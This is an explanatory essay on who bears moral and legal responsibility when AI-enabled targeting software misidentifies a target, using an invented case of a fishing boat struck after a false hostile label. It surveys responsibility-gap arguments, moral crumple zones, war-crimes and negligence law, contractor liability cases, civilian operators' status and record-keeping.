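### A fishing boat labelled hostile

In an invented example, a navy at war pays a contractor to watch a strait. The contractor owns the sensors, employs the operator and licenses its detection software from a second company. One night the software labels a nine-metre fishing boat as an enemy drone boat carrying explosives, with 92% confidence. The operator, who has several other alerts waiting, passes this one on after 40 seconds without asking for a camera image. The boat could reach a nearby frigate in six minutes. The frigate's commander could have a helicopter film the boat within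 three minutes, but orders a missile strike at once. The strike kills the three people on board.

In tests, four in ten of the small boats that the software labelled hostile were harmless, so its precision for small boats was 60%, whatever figure the screen showed. Who is to blame for a wrong detection depends heavily on who knew how often these labels were wrong.

| Who knew about the error rate | Who is mainly to blame |
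|---|---|
| Only the software company, which hid it | The software company |
| The navy's purchasing office, which told nobody at sea | The officials who failed to pass it on |
| The operator, from dismissing many similar alerts | The operator, for passing on the label without a warning |
| The commander | The commander, for firing without a second look |
| Nobody, because nobody had tested small boats | Whoever should have required the test |
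| Nobody, because the fault first appeared that night, despite careful testing | Possibly no one |

The commander bears some blame in most of these versions, because about one such label in 12 would be wrong even if the 92% figure were accurate, and the commander could have used the helicopter.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, according to some philosophers, it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. The argument has five steps:

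1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual divides this control. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, and a user who runs it that way accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
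3. The maker of a learning machine can't fully specify its behaviour. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, and some machines keep learning after delivery.
4. The user often can't supervise the machine, because it has information the user lacks or works too fast.
5. For some errors, therefore, neither the maker nor the user had enough control to be responsible.

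Matthias thought society would keep using such machines anyway and would need new rules. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded instead that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Sparrow argued that in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, partly out of respect for the dead and their relatives. The paper considers whether programmers, commanders or the machine itself could be held responsible. Programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and if they disclosed a limitation, responsibility passes to those who used the weapon anyway. Commanders accept a risk when they deploy a weapon, as they do with artillery, but blaming them becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more of its own targets. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

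Sparrow's main example was a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, whereas the software in the fishing boat case only put a label on a screen. But Sparrow thought a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision, such as a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe.

The third step is only partly true of the fishing boat. Nobody could have predicted how the system would label this boat, but testers could measure how often such labels were wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against an individual error, but an artillery officer is responsible for firing near a village even without a guarantee about each shell. Knowing an error rate seems to give people enough control to be responsible for the errors, provided they can act on it by holding fire or looking again.

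The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Matthias counts supervision as impossible when it would cost too much, as well as when it is impossible in principle. But a navy that gives one operator more alerts than anyone could check has made a spending decision, and whoever made it can be held accountable. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That is probably too sweeping, because a fault can appear despite careful testing and sensible staffing. Such a case resembles a malfunction in a reliable missile, however, and Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault; the objection was to weapons that make this the normal result.

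### Three replies

One reply is that commanders accept the known risks of what they use. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases, people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying an "autonomous" weapon and for everything that follows. This argument is convincing if the frigate's commander knew the error rate, but less so if the commander had seen only the 92% figure. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility across the whole chain of command. An admiral who approved the software without asking how it performed on small boats could then bear more of the blame, and the frigate's commander less. Devitt similarly points out that armed forces assign responsibility through command, not direct control.

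Spreading responsibility also makes it easier to avoid. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes where "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The commander blames the intelligence, and the people who prepared it blame pressure from their superiors.

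Another reply is that the state answers for its forces, whichever individual was at fault. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?* quotes the British government's position that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons. That position is about whether the law applies, and someone could accept it and still find no individual to blame. A state can apologise, explain and pay compensation, which may be what some relatives want, but others will want the person responsible punished.

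A third group of writers would assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone take a prestigious office on condition that they answer for what the machine does, even if they have no other link to its actions. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who would allow autonomous weapons only if a person has accepted responsibility beforehand. Australia already does something like this for military AI. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and a written record of every delegation, and forbids transferring accountability to a technology.

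Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, but an officer who has to sign for the software has a good reason to ask for its results on small boats before anything goes wrong. The officer also needs the power to refuse to sign, or the navy has only chosen its scapegoat in advance. Devitt's "advance control directive", in which commanders make some decisions before a mission, would help because it works like a contract. After an incident, investigators could check whether the system had stayed within the agreed limits.

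### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the person nearest to the failure.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off pumps that would have helped. Early headlines blamed human error, but the managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, one of which had clogged and set off the accident.

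Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated its own reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

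Elish also describes a case where the operators did not take the blame for a machine's failure. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its screen misled technicians into thinking it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are therefore more likely to become moral crumple zones after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which they seemed to have a chance to step in.

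An operator with hundreds of sensors could easily end up in this position. In the fishing boat case, there is a record of a person pressing a button after 40 seconds, and the software company can truthfully say that its product only made a suggestion. One person can't properly check 303 alerts a day, the number in the earlier glider example, and usually has no say over the threshold or the staffing. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. In another chapter, Devitt calls people in this position "cooked apples" rather than bad apples, and expects society to punish them but not the people who build and maintain the system.

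But Elish's idea fits some cases badly. The frigate's commander gave the order, so the operator may well escape blame. If the software misses a real drone boat, the operator sees nothing and has the same excuse as the Therac-25 technicians. An operator who had ten spare minutes and a working camera but didn't use it had real control, so blaming them is fair. After the Minab school strike, critics first blamed AI, which is the reverse of what Elish describes. Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known civilian accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

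A navy could check for this problem in advance by giving several competent operators the same screen, queue and 40-second limit. If nearly all of them forward the mistaken detection of a fishing boat, this setup is at fault.

### The operator and the commander

An honest mistake is rarely a war crime. Bo notes that war crimes involving attacks generally require intent, so the operator and the commander both have a strong defence if they believed the boat was hostile. A navy could still charge the commander, or an operator in uniform, with performing a duty negligently, which is an offence under both British and American service law. A contractor's employee would more likely lose their job, or in an extreme case face an ordinary criminal charge such as gross negligence manslaughter. The misleading figure of 92% would help the defence, unless the prosecution could prove that the operator knew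 it was misleading.

Devitt defines recklessness as foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, and negligence as failing to consider a probable harm. A commander who knew the error rate and still fired without using the helicopter was reckless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge. Bo expects cases about AI to depend more on what risks people could foresee and on failures to supervise.

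The prosecution would also have to show what level of risk was too high. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon unlawful in itself, and finds no agreement. A court could use human error rates for comparison, but few figures exist. In the invented case, a commander who fired at ten boats with this label without further checks would hit four harmless ones on average, which would be very hard to justify.

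A commander can also be liable for subordinates' crimes. The ICC's statute covers a military commander who "should have known" about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. A more basic problem in the fishing boat case is that the subordinate must have committed a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't. The software can't commit one either. As of May 2025, according to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

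### The state

Under international law, a country's armed forces are an organ of the state, so the state is responsible for what they do. The commander's order is enough to make the attack an act of the state. A claimant does not have to show that the navy controlled the software or the contractor, or that any individual had a guilty mind. The claimant must show that the attack broke the law, for example because the commander failed to take a feasible precaution. The unused helicopter makes a breach fairly likely here. If there had been no time for a second look and the commander's belief was reasonable, the state could argue that it had broken no rule.

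People harmed by a wrong detection struggle to find a court that can hear their claim. American law bars claims against the government that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime. In Britain, combat immunity protects the government against many negligence claims over active operations. Courts elsewhere generally can't hear a case about what a foreign navy did in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear one only if both countries consent. Governments sometimes pay without accepting liability. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would owe compensation without anyone having to prove a crime. This would help relatives even in the case in the table's last row, where no individual was at fault.

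### The software company

Relatives could sue the software company for negligence or for selling a defective product. They would have to show that the software was defective, or that the company failed to warn its customer, and that this caused the deaths. The company would reply that two people had made decisions after the software applied its label and before the missile was fired.

In the United States, it could also use the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a Supreme Court case from 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court protected a supplier of military equipment from such claims if three conditions are met:

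- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Under the last condition, a company that hid the error rate would lose the defence, but one that disclosed it to the purchasing office might keep it, even if the frigate's crew never saw the figure. The first condition is hard to apply to trained software. A government can specify that a hatch opens outwards, but nobody specifies how a neural network should tell a fishing boat from a drone boat. A required detection rate may be precise, but it doesn't mean that officials chose the feature that went wrong. Courts will have to decide whether such a requirement satisfies the condition.

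Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992, reasoning that the rule protecting the government from claims over combatant activities also protected the weapons' makers. A 2026 Supreme Court decision about a service contractor makes such broad protection harder to defend.

### The service contractor

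The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base under the contractor Fluor. Base rules required Fluor to keep such workers in "constant view" when they were away from their work sites, but he moved around undetected for nearly an hour and killed five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Winston Hencely, a soldier left permanently disabled after confronting the bomber, sued the company for negligence.

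The lower courts blocked the suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed them six to three. It held that a contractor is protected when the government ordered or authorised the conduct at issue, which was not true of Fluor's alleged failure to follow the government's instructions. Hencely still has to prove negligence.

The wording of the contract is therefore very important in the fishing boat case. If it required a camera image before the operator passed on a hostile label, the contractor broke its instructions and has little protection. If it required operators to forward every hostile label within a minute, the contractor did what the navy asked. A vague phrase such as "naval oversight", which the Ministry of Defence uses for Atlantic Net without defining it, would leave both sides room to argue. Unlike Hencely, an American soldier,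 the relatives would also face the risk that a court finds a contractor owes no duty of care to people whom its customer attacks in a war.

According to an August 2026 Congressional Research Service note on the ruling, the dissenting judges worried that a contractor on trial would try to blame the military, so the court might have to examine military decisions, demand sensitive documents and take testimony from serving personnel. Congress could pass a law to reverse or confirm the ruling.

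The decision applies only in the United States. A British court would probably start from ordinary negligence law. The ICC can't try either company, because it has jurisdiction only over individuals.

### When contractor staff take a direct part in hostilities

The contractor's operator is a civilian, and in an armed conflict the enemy may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's non-binding 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy. The causal link between the act and that harm must be direct, which it can be if the act is an integral part of a coordinated operation. The act must also be meant to support one side against the other. The guidance counts passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation,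 and the American military manual likewise includes relaying information "of immediate use in combat operations".

Passing on the alert about the fishing boat very probably meets all three conditions, because the operator reported a specific target to a commander who could attack it within minutes. An engineer who had retrained the software months earlier probably didn't take a direct part, since retraining it only added to the navy's general capability. The hard cases fall between these two. An operator who sends headquarters a weekly summary of ship movements is closer to the engineer, while one who moves a sensor to help a frigate track a submarine is closer to the operator who passed on the alert. Job titles don't determine whether someone took a direct part, and the same employee could do all of this work in one week.

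A civilian operator who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. The ICRC thinks that protection returns when the act ends, but American lawyers reject this for people who take part repeatedly. An operator who forwards targets on every shift might even count as a member of the armed forces, who can be attacked at any time. The control room is probably a lawful target whatever the operator's status, because it contributes to military action, so cleaners and neighbours are at risk too.

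An enemy can't prosecute a captured soldier just for fighting lawfully, but it can prosecute a civilian operator under its own criminal law. In a war between states, contractors authorised to accompany the armed forces are entitled to prisoner-of-war status. That status guarantees decent treatment but not immunity from such a prosecution. It is unclear whether an operator in a control room at home counts as accompanying the armed forces. Technicians on a company's vessels are more likely to be captured.

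A navy can avoid most of these problems by having a sailor decide which alerts go to the commander. Britain also lets company employees join as "sponsored reserves", whom the armed forces can call up to do their usual job in uniform. The Royal Air Force's refuelling aircraft partly depend on these reservists. Employees who served this way would be lawful targets like any other member of the forces, but would have a combatant's legal protection if captured.

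### What to record

Most of the legal questions about the fishing boat depend on facts that somebody has to record at the time.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether anyone had tested the version in use that night |
| Alert threshold, with the name of whoever set it | Whether someone had loosened it, and on whose authority |
| Alerts shown, as they appeared on the screen | Whether the operator saw only "92%" or also a warning about small boats |
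| Time taken, and the number of alerts waiting | Whether the operator could have asked for a camera image |
| Reasons given by the operator and the commander | What each thought the other had checked |
| Original sensor data | Whether an independent expert would have recognised a fishing boat |
| Test results, with a list of who received them | Who knew the error rate |

The last record is easy to overlook because it comes from the purchase rather than the watch, but it distinguishes the versions of the case in the first table. Under a service contract, the company may hold nearly all the other records and could also be the defendant. The navy should therefore receive its own copies automatically, in a form that neither side can alter without leaving a trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry for systems that control several software agents or a swarm of drones. Each agent or drone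 would have its own entry, so that investigators could trace an act to a commander even after the drone no longer existed.

### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these records secret. An enemy who learned the threshold could design a boat to stay below it, and one who saw the reasons for past decisions could learn to imitate a fishing crew. But investigators and judges with security clearance could still examine the records in private, and the government could give the relatives a summary. Secrecy is much harder to defend if it also keeps the records from people with clearance. The navy that made the mistake shouldn't be the only one to decide who sees them.

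The objection about speed applies to only one item in the table, the reasons for a decision. A computer can save the version, the threshold, the screen and the time without slowing anybody down. But if an operator spent 30 seconds explaining each of 303 alerts a day, that would add two and a half hours of work. With six minutes to act, the commander can't write a report, but a voice recorder could capture what people said, as in an airliner's cockpit, and they could add their reasons afterwards. Aegis already kept data tapes in 1988, and investigators used them to establish that Flight 655 had been climbing.

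A more serious objection is that recording can change how people behave. An operator who expects investigators to examine every dismissed alert may forward all the doubtful ones, because the commander then shares the blame. The commander would get more false alarms and have less time for each alert. A navy can reduce this pressure by reviewing forwarded and dismissed alerts equally closely, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes that operators report themselves.
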